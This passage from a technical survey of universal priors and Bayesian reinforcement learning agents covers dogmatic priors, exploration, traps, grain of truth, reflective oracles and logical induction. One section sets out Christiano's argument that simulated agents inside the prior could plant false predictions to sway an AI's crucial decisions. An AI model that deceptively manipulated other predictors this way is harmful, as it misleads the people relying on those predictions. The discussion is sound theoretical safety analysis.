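The sum runs over universal machines U, and the hyperprior H gives each one a positive weight. Young proves that these averages are exactly the ordinary universal priors. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture of the same hypotheses, so it equals the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, Young shows how to reproduce any single machine's prior by giving nearly all the weight to another machine with a very similar prior.

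So averaging replaces the choice of machine with a choice of hyperprior, as Young says. For example, suppose an agent that has seen eight zeros gives equal weight to the toy machine and to the first altered version, which favours a one by 8 to 1. The average still favours a one, by 2.7 to 1. The average would favour a zero only if the altered machine had less than 22% of the weight. The agent also cannot weight all universal machines equally, because there are infinitely many of them.

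Young's method lets an agent learn which machines predict well. After seeing several separate sequences from the same source, the agent updates each machine's weight and uses the new weights for the next sequence. If the hyperprior gives the true source a weight of one in a million, the average's total logarithmic loss exceeds the true source's by at most 20 bits over all the sequences. For 1,000 sequences, that is at most 0.02 bits per sequence on average. A poor initial choice therefore matters less as the number of sequences grows, but the bound still depends on the hyperprior, just as Solomonoff's bound depends on the machine.

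Young also proves that including non-universal machines in the average does not change the family of priors. He suggests that this partly answers Hutter's problem of finding natural machines, because a theory that permits arbitrary weights on all universal machines cannot identify which of them, if any, are better suited to induction.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might have a more dangerous bias. The prior does not penalize a program for running a long time, so some short programs may simulate entire universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realize that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and might want to influence those decisions. A slightly longer program could simulate the universe and output the data at some easily specified place in it. If the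 inhabitants guessed which place such programs would read from, they could write a copy of another agent's observations there, followed by a false continuation.

The inhabitants' hypothesis needs enough prior weight to compete with the correct one. Suppose the correct hypothesis takes 300 bits to specify which of the data streams in our universe the agent receives, beyond the bits that describe the laws of physics. The inhabitants can ignore streams that do not affect important decisions. If only one stream in 2²⁰⁰ matters, they can divide their efforts among the remaining 2¹⁰⁰, and specifying one of these takes 100 bits instead of 300. This saving of 200 bits is reduced by any extra bits needed to describe their universe and the place where they write, and to account for the effort they spend on other projects. If their hypothesis is still 10 bits shorter overall, the odds are about 1,000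 to 1 in its favour. Evidence does not change these odds while the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so the inhabitants could wait for a crucial decision before writing anything false.

The bound on total error limits how often this can work, because each failed prediction reduces the weight of the hypotheses that made it. But the bound does not limit when the errors occur, and a single error at a crucial moment may be enough.

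A more direct objection is that the correct hypothesis could use the same shortcut. If a short program can pick out the data streams on which important decisions depend, it can do so without simulating scheming inhabitants, who then lose their advantage. The argument therefore depends on the plausible but unproven assumption that evolved agents can recognize what is important more easily than a program can define it.

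Critics can also question whether the inhabitants could find their targets. A universe simulated by a program cannot contain an exact calculation of M, so the inhabitants would have to reason about M's users without simulating them exactly. The users might also discourage manipulation by committing to ignore it. But M only adds up the weights of programs, so to do this the users would need to change the predictor or overrule it.

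Another possible remedy is to penalize long computations. Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under this measure, simulating a universe for 10¹²⁰ steps adds about 400 bits to a program's complexity. But if the correct hypothesis also has to simulate a universe, it receives a similar penalty, so the penalty helps only if there is a faster way to predict the data accurately.

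Christiano's argument depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated. These lengths vary with the choice of universal machine, so the inhabitants' hypothesis could outweigh the correct hypothesis on one machine and have negligible weight on another.

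## Whether good prediction leads to good action

A poor prior does limited harm to an agent that only predicts, because each failed prediction lowers the weight of the hypotheses that produced it. An agent that acts also determines which predictions it tests. If its prior makes an action look bad, it may never take that action and so never learn that the prior was wrong.

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish two kinds of learning. An agent learns on-policy if it learns the value of the policy it is following, and off-policy if it learns the value of some other policy, usually the best one. The convergence theorems for Bayesian mixtures are on-policy. If an agent follows π, and the true environment μ has positive prior weight, then with probability one

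V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows. AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own policy will bring. But as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, it generally does not learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions has the same limit, since it covers only the histories that the agent's own policy produces.

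### A test the agent never makes

Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action leads irreversibly either to a reward of 1 on every step, which the agent gives a probability of 0.4, or to a reward of 0 on every step, with probability 0.6. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.4 per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe action. The safe action gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so the agent's probabilities for them don't change. The agent then faces the same choice again, and never takes the risky action.

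If the risky action would have led to the higher reward, the agent misses out on 500,000 in reward over a million steps, even though all its predictions were correct. Patience doesn't help, because trying the risky action even once commits the agent for the rest of its future.

### Optimal in the end

A standard that doesn't depend on the prior compares the agent's policy with the best one for the true environment. Let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy can attain in μ from history h onward. The gap is

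V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero in all of them. There are several versions of the standard:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability one, the gap tends to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability one, the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to zero.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap at step t tends to zero as t grows.

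Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. A policy that plays the bad machine only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps. It is weakly optimal, but the gap is at least 1 − γ at each mistake, so it is not optimal in either of the other senses.

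A randomized policy can explore forever and still be strongly optimal. For example, a policy that plays the bad machine with probability 1/t at step t also makes infinitely many mistakes, but it is strongly optimal because its value averages over its own random choices and the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

### Why optimality is hard to reach

Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour, and so is not even weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It does so once it expects to lose more reward by running any experiment than it would gain from the result, even though better options may remain untested. Orseau's proof also covers every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

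Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, can meet the strong standard. Suppose one does, and consider an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps account for just over a quarter of the total discounted weight, so there must be a step T after which the policy never takes "down" 29 times in a row.

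In a modified environment, a run of 29 "downs" after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for the 29th and every later "down". The policy never completes the run, so its history is the same in both environments and its value is at most 0.5. Taking "down" from any point onward is worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.755, so the gap stays above 1/4 forever. Kim and Lee state that, for any tolerance ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to eventually keep the gap within ε in every computable environment.

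The proof requires a policy whose actions are fixed in advance, because otherwise T is not a definite number. A random policy can keep making long runs of "down", with a probability that shrinks to zero.

A deterministic computable policy also cannot be weakly optimal. An environment can compute the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 only for other actions, so the policy always receives 0 when it could have received 1. Putnam used the same argument against computable predictors.

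Some ways of discounting rule out weak optimality. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step t gives half its remaining weight to the next t steps. To test a plan that yields reward only after those t steps, it must run the test for as long as it has already been running. If it keeps running such tests, its average reward is permanently lower, and if it stops, it may miss a better plan.

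### A prior that forbids exploration

Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen universal prior can hold AIXI to almost any policy. Let π be any computable policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. Then

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

is also a universal mixture. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so evidence never changes their relative weights, and ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. The agent therefore obeys π as long as that prediction is above ε.

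With ε = 0.01, the agent gives 99% of its weight to the threat and will stick to any policy from which it expects a reward above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a game with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although guessing by coin toss would be right half the time.

As a predictor, ξ′ is hardly worse than ξ. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/200 as much probability as ξ does, so its total logarithmic loss is at most ln 200, or about 5.3, higher. The invariance theorem protects predictors against a bad choice of machine in this way, but no such theorem exists for AIXI. Requiring machines to have short interpreters for each other does not help much either. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine behind ξ′ can run the original machine's programs with only 7 extra bits.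 An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the original machine has to contain little more than descriptions of the original machine, π and ε, which can all be short. Leike and Hutter nevertheless regard the dogmatic machine as unnatural.

They also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The universal machine that defines this prior reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions before passing them to the environment. Every action then has the same expected result, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

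Dogmatic priors also undermine the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure is defined with a different universal machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum for some choice of machine. For instance, a universal mixture could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the agent's first action determines whether its reward is 1 or 0 forever. Every deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish between policies either, since every policy is Pareto optimal.

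A subjective Bayesian can correctly answer that an agent 99% sure that disobedience means ruin is right to obey. But Bayesians who defend arbitrary priors usually add that evidence will correct those priors, and here it never does. The example depends on the ruin being permanent. If the hypothesis class contains only MDPs in which the agent can always return to any state, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

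### Exploring on purpose

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Lattimore and Hutter did this for deterministic environments with a constant discount factor. Their agent has a list of all computable environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of log t random actions. The agent explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps on average, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one.

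The bursts have to get longer, because bursts of any fixed length could miss a reward like the one behind the 29 "downs". But this makes the guarantee extremely slow to take effect. With γ = 0.99, the proof relies on bursts of 367 steps to rule out an average gap of 0.1, and the agent does not start bursts that long until about step 10¹⁵⁹.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores more selectively. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment.

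The proof uses on-policy learning to get an off-policy result. A Thompson sampler sometimes follows the best policy for each environment that keeps a positive weight, so it learns to predict what those policies produce. The environments it samples are then increasingly likely to match the true one on those policies, including the true environment's best policy. A policy that is best for the sampled environment is therefore nearly best for the true one.

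Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In a counterexample from the same paper, one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other starts a detour that gives no reward. The agent also considers infinitely many variants in which the detour starts to lead to something better after step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on. It can rule out a variant only once that step has passed. The agent therefore occasionally draws one of the remaining variants and starts the detour, which commits it to the detour's second step even though turning back would be better. This happens less often over time, but with probability one it never stops happening.

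A Thompson sampler can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent in the short run because it explores without considering how much reward it gives up. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999. One of the others always pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent does not know which one pays 1. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy stays with the first machine and earns a total of 1 less than it would have earned on the best machine. A Thompson sampler that draws a new hypothesis on every step searches for the best machine and earns about 500 less on average.

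Knowledge-seeking agents, which Orseau developed, ignore reward and choose the actions from which they expect to learn the most. If a new stretch of experience extends the history from h to h′, the information gain is

IG = Σ w(ν | h′) · log( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) )

where w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν after history h. In the safe-or-risky problem, the safe action has an information gain of zero. The risky action settles the question and has an expected gain of 0.97 bits, so a knowledge-seeking agent takes it immediately. Lattimore's agent BayesExp is Bayes-optimal most of the time but has phases of this kind of exploration. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

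For some years nobody knew whether any random policy could be strongly optimal for all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) then described such a policy, called Inq. It requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not keep looking further ahead as it ages.

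Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each length m, it also considers the "expedition" of m steps with the highest expected information gain, including any that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain )

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. Inq makes a new random decision at every step, so the chance of completing a given three-step expedition through these decisions is at most 1 in 46,656. This is inefficient, but an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would have a large gap whenever it set out on one.

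Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a limited amount of information. The expected gain from every expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. By then the agent can accurately predict the results of any plan of a given length, including plans it does not carry out, and can choose the best. Inq stops exploring only when there is little left to learn, unlike AIXI, which may stop because it expects experiments to sacrifice too much reward.

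No computer can run Inq with the full class of environments, and no computable policy can match its guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids where one cell gave a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it again matched BayesExp but did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampler moved at random whenever it sampled an environment where the reward was too far away to plan for. These tests show that Inq's way of exploring can work, but the grids contained nothing dangerous.

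### Recovery and regret

Asymptotic optimality takes no account of what the agent lost while it was learning. Leike and colleagues link it to regret by assuming recoverability, the condition that an agent can make up for a bad start by switching to the best policy. Formally,

sup over π of | E under π*[ V*(μ, h) ] − E under π[ V*(μ, h) ] | → 0

as t grows, where h is the history after t steps and π* is the best policy for μ.

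Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose that undoing a mistake can take up to ten steps, during which the agent receives no reward. With γ = 0.99, the next ten steps always have 9.6% of the total weight on future rewards, so the share a mistake can lose never shrinks and the environment is not recoverable. If the reward at step t instead has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the next ten steps have about 5% of the total at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. This share tends to zero, so the environment is recoverable.

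In a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions. Without recoverability, even the policy with the highest discounted value may have regret that grows in proportion to time, because it may accept a permanent later loss for an early gain.

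### What exploration costs where there are traps

In the safe-or-risky problem, which is not recoverable, asymptotic optimality requires the agent to risk a permanent loss. If the risky action leads to a reward of 1, an asymptotically optimal policy must eventually take it, since otherwise the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value stays at 0.5. The agent cannot distinguish the good version of the problem from the bad one until it takes that action, so a policy that is asymptotically optimal in both must take it with probability one in both. In the bad version, the policy then earns 0 forever, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal because every other policy would also earn 0 from that point, making the gap zero.

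The agent estimates that this policy earns 0.4 per step in the long run, compared with 0.5 for playing safe. Even if the good outcome had only a 1% chance, the agent would have to take the risk and could expect only 0.01. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent meets the strong standard if it destroys itself on its first step and receives 0 from then on whatever it does.

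Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved a formal version of this concern. If an agent is asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, then with probability one it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent cannot get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward in the true environment, because an agent that already earns the maximum has no reason to look for more. When an agent earns less than the maximum, some untried sequence of actions might always lead to a higher reward, so the agent must keep trying everything it still can.

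Asymptotic optimality is therefore a useful standard only where agents can recover from mistakes. There it holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, and under the conditions on discounting it also implies sublinear regret. Where there are traps, Bayes-optimality is a better standard, because a Bayes-optimal agent weighs the danger of an experiment before trying it. But how well the agent acts depends on its prior, and with a dogmatic prior it can act very badly.

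An agent may be able to rely on someone else's knowledge instead. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that considers a set of plausible environments, whose size is set by a single parameter, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action and learns from the results. The mentor might be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

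Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of handing over a decision tends to zero. Under an assumption about the agent's hypothesis class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before. In the safe-or-risky problem, the agent would avoid the risky action unless the mentor took it. It would miss the higher reward if the mentor was too timid, and a reckless mentor could still lead it into the trap.

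## Whether the true environment must be among the hypotheses

The guarantees for Thompson sampling, Inq and Bayesian mixtures in general assume realizability. If the true environment is missing from the class, Bayes' rule does not reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

### When every hypothesis is false

A coin lands heads half the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. It weights them equally. After 100 heads in 200 flips, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

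(0.6 × 0.4)¹⁰⁰ / (0.3 × 0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 630,000

The agent first gave heads a probability of 0.45. It now gives heads almost 0.6, which is twice as far from the truth. It will pay 55 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and lose five cents per flip on average for as long as it plays. A statistician would notice that a coin with a bias of 0.6 produces so few heads less than 1% of the time, and would look for another hypothesis, but the agent has no other to turn to.

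Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. If the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution μ outside the class, the agent's weights concentrate on the hypotheses ν with the smallest relative entropy

D(μ, ν) = Σₓ μ(x) ln( μ(x) / ν(x) )

For the fair coin, this is 0.020 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.087 for the 0.3 hypothesis. The difference, 0.067, is the average amount each flip adds to the log odds. The bound on a mixture's total logarithmic loss still holds, but it only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as the better of two bad hypotheses.

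If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the agent may never settle on one. For example, an agent might have only two hypotheses about a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. The agent is nearly certain most of the time, but it switches which hypothesis it favors infinitely often.

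A false hypothesis does no harm if it leads to the same actions as the truth, but the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy may lead to different ones. Suppose that on each step the agent sees ten fair coin flips, then receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 if it took action α and 0.4 if it took β. The agent has two hypotheses. One describes the coins correctly but swaps the two reward probabilities. The other describes the rewards correctly but gives every coin a 0.6 chance of heads. Their relative entropies are 0.08 and 0.20 respectively, so the agent becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis that is wrong about rewards. It then takes β forever and loses 0.2 per step on average. This happens because relative entropy counts every prediction error, including those irrelevant to the agent's goal.

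### An agent inside its world

The usual remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis class. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the class. In general, a Bayes-optimal agent needs more computing power than the environments it considers, which is a problem if the environment contains agents like itself.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that runs as a small automaton inside a universal computer. One such computer is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. If the agent's inputs and outputs are its only contact with the rest of the grid, it faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. The environment always has greater capacity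 than the agent, however large the agent is. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent should keep adapting instead of converging on a fixed solution.

Their result does not by itself exclude the true environment from the agent's hypothesis class. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, so a small agent could include them as a hypothesis, but it could not work out what they imply for a grid that contains the agent and much else.

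Other learners also make this difficult, even in a game whose rules everyone knows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypothesis may not help. Suppose Alice's best policy is not in the class of policies that Bob considers. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best policy may change to one that is missing from Alice's class. If Alice adds Bob's new policy, her best policy may change again. They need a class that already contains the best policies of agents who use that class.

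### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what follows if the players have such a class. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and maximizes its expected discounted reward given its beliefs about the others' strategies. The theorem's main condition is that the true distribution over histories is absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution each player expects. This holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that its prior puts positive weight on the strategies the others actually use.

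A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. Kalai and Lehrer proved that for every ε > 0, with probability one, the players eventually behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

The proof first uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that each player's forecasts of the actual play become accurate. Each player then chooses a best response to an accurate forecast. Players may remain wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes, but in these games some approximate equilibrium still produces nearly the same play as theirs.

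In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a small class of strategies contains a best response to whatever weights a player gives its members. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For each time t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until time t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that defects only after the opponent does. Two players who each choose a best response from the class end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

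Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. After defecting, a player might now want to cooperate once more, in case its opponent is playing tit for tat, and give up if the opponent keeps defecting, but no strategy in the class does this. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that contains its own best responses.

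Matching pennies shows why many researchers thought the problem might have no general solution. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. However, a Bayesian player always has a best response that does not randomize. If both players use such strategies and learn to predict each other, whoever is losing should switch. John Nachbar proved impossibility theorems based on versions of this difficulty, as did Dean Foster and Peyton Young.

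### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program cannot answer by itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and it means "does T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" The program may use random bits and may also query the oracle, so some queries concern the oracle's own answers. The oracle must obey two rules:

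- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, output 0 if the answer is yes, and output 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes would make the program always output 0, so the answer should have been no. A definite no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither rule applies. With p = 0.3, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answer probabilities exist for all queries at once.

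Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class that contains its own Bayesian agents:

1. They take every program that can query the oracle and treat it as an environment. Some programs may never produce an output. The oracle's answers share out the missing probability between 0 and 1, and a binary search over p finds the result. Every program therefore defines proper probabilities, not just a semimeasure.
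2. They form a Bayesian mixture of these environments. A program with access to the oracle can compute the mixture's predictions as closely as required. The weights at each step depend only on the mixture's probabilities for earlier steps, so the definition is not circular. The mixture belongs to the class.
3. They write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the agent's two actions. The agent queries whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β otherwise. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes α.

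If the values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, because either action is optimal. This avoids the problem with ties that makes AIXI hard to compute. Because the agent's policy needs only the oracle, an environment that contains several such agents is also in the class.

The impossibility theorems do not apply to the construction because it violates their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem requires, roughly, that for every random policy, the class contain a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability. But the oracle class contains a policy that, at step t, uses the oracle to find what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is one of these programs, and the t-th program's action at step t has probability zero under the policy that does the opposite.

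Foster and Young's argument adds a small random number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so Bayesian players never randomize. The oracle construction allows only payoffs that its programs can compute. There are only countably many of these, so Foster and Young's random payoffs are not among them, with probability one. The two results are therefore compatible, but equilibrium in the oracle class depends on ties that a tiny change in payoffs could break.

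### What the solution assumes

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explicitly constructs the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs, which the 2016 work had not done. It also constructs a strategy, ζ, such that for each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it. Each player expects its opponents to follow ζ and chooses a best response, which is itself in the class. In any computable repeated game, the players' behaviour then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players need not know that their opponents are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed they must.

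If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to play nearly best responses. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats ααβ and the other always plays α. The second player wins a third of the rounds, although it could win all of them by repeating ββα. Both players continue like this forever because their dogmatic priors lead them to expect zero reward for any deviation. If players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that they play nearly best responses approaches one, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. As with asymptotic optimality, however, they may first do themselves permanent damage.

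No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one in the limit. It builds larger and larger tables of answers, checks each table by running the programs in it for a limited time, and backtracks when a table breaks the rules. The strategies are therefore limit computable too.

A more serious assumption is that all players use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they break ties and how they treat programs that never finish, so a strategy that depends on one oracle may be missing from a class built on another. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An opponent that does not use an oracle causes no difficulty if its strategy is computable, since the class contains every computable strategy.

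*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. Each hypothesis is a whole universe containing the agent, so the hypothesis class must include universes with agents that reason about the class. The paper gives one solution with reflective oracles and another with a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the mixture's own predictions.

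| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Output of any program | Next prediction of the mixture |
| Programs that never finish | Oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 | Missing probability adds nothing to the prediction |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries per output bit | Unlimited | Limited to a number fixed beforehand |
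| Planning | Unlimited horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's theory because it does not assign missing probability arbitrarily, but its agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If that number grows without limit and the approximation keeps improving, each agent's policy becomes nearly a best response to its own beliefs. If the number stays fixed, this can fail for some choices of universal machine, even with a grain of truth.

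### Logical induction

An agent without an oracle may have a true hypothesis but be unable to compute what it implies. The probability axioms do not allow for this, since they require a probability of one for every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces this requirement with one a computer can meet.

Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is any polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares. It exploits the market if, across all outcomes consistent with the proofs so far, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader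 can exploit.

If the prices of "A" and "not A" kept adding up to 98 cents for new choices of A, a trader could buy both shares each time and profit without risk, as in a Dutch book. Its gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices for the two must approach a total of $1. Under the betting argument for the probability axioms, a reasoner must avoid any sure loss, but a logical inductor may lose a finite amount while it learns.

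Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm combines the traders and finds prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders continuously as prices change. This continuity requirement also deals with self-reference. If a sentence states that its own price on a given day is below 50 cents, a price below 50 cents makes it true and any other price makes it false. The prices of such sentences approach 50 cents as the specified day gets later, much as a reflective oracle answers at random.

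A logical inductor can recognize patterns long before it can prove them. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 even when the proofs take far longer to find. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. However, the theory gives no useful limit on how long this convergence takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also covers only belief, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

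Traders don't need to make predictions about everything. The trader that buys both "A" and "not A" uses only one fact about their total price, yet it can correct the market. A logical inductor therefore learns from partial descriptions of the truth, as an infra-Bayesian agent does.

### A larger class or weaker hypotheses

Researchers disagree about whether reflective oracles have solved the grain-of-truth problem. Leike and colleagues call their result a formal and general solution, while Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem open because they want a class that is both general and natural. The oracle class meets the mathematical requirement of containing its own Bayesian agents, but it does not give an agent with limited computing power a way to model others with the same limits. The result is also hard to apply to idealized agents that developed separately, because it assumes a shared oracle.

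Another response is to drop assumptions about the environment and try to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given list. But Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning this usually takes too much data.

Partial hypotheses weaken the requirement that a hypothesis be true of the environment, because a partial hypothesis can be true without specifying the opponent's behaviour. In some cases they can also be learned efficiently. In matching pennies, an agent that assumes nothing about its opponent can win half the rounds on average by choosing at random, which is as often as each player wins in equilibrium. This guarantee requires no oracle and holds even if the opponent is far more powerful than the agent.

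This approach does less well in the prisoner's dilemma. If the opponent may do anything, the worst case is that it always defects, so always defecting gives the best guarantee. Players with the right class of complete strategies may learn to cooperate. An agent with partial hypotheses can aim for the same result only if it also considers something like "the opponent cooperates as long as I do".

Partial hypotheses seem better for an agent with limited computing power, since it can seldom expect to have a complete and correct description of other agents. It can always satisfy realizability by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but this usually helps little unless its hypothesis class also contains a stronger hypothesis that is true.

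## Whether imprecise beliefs serve an agent that updates over time

Most arguments for representing belief by a set of distributions concern a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps must also revise the set as evidence arrives and make later choices that are consistent with its earlier ones. Critics argue that an agent with imprecise beliefs fails at both.

### Evidence that makes belief less precise

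Suppose someone tosses two coins out of the agent's sight. The agent knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of the other. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. A reliable witness then reports only that the two coins landed the same way up. If q is the unknown coin's probability of heads,

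Pr(fair coin heads | match) = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

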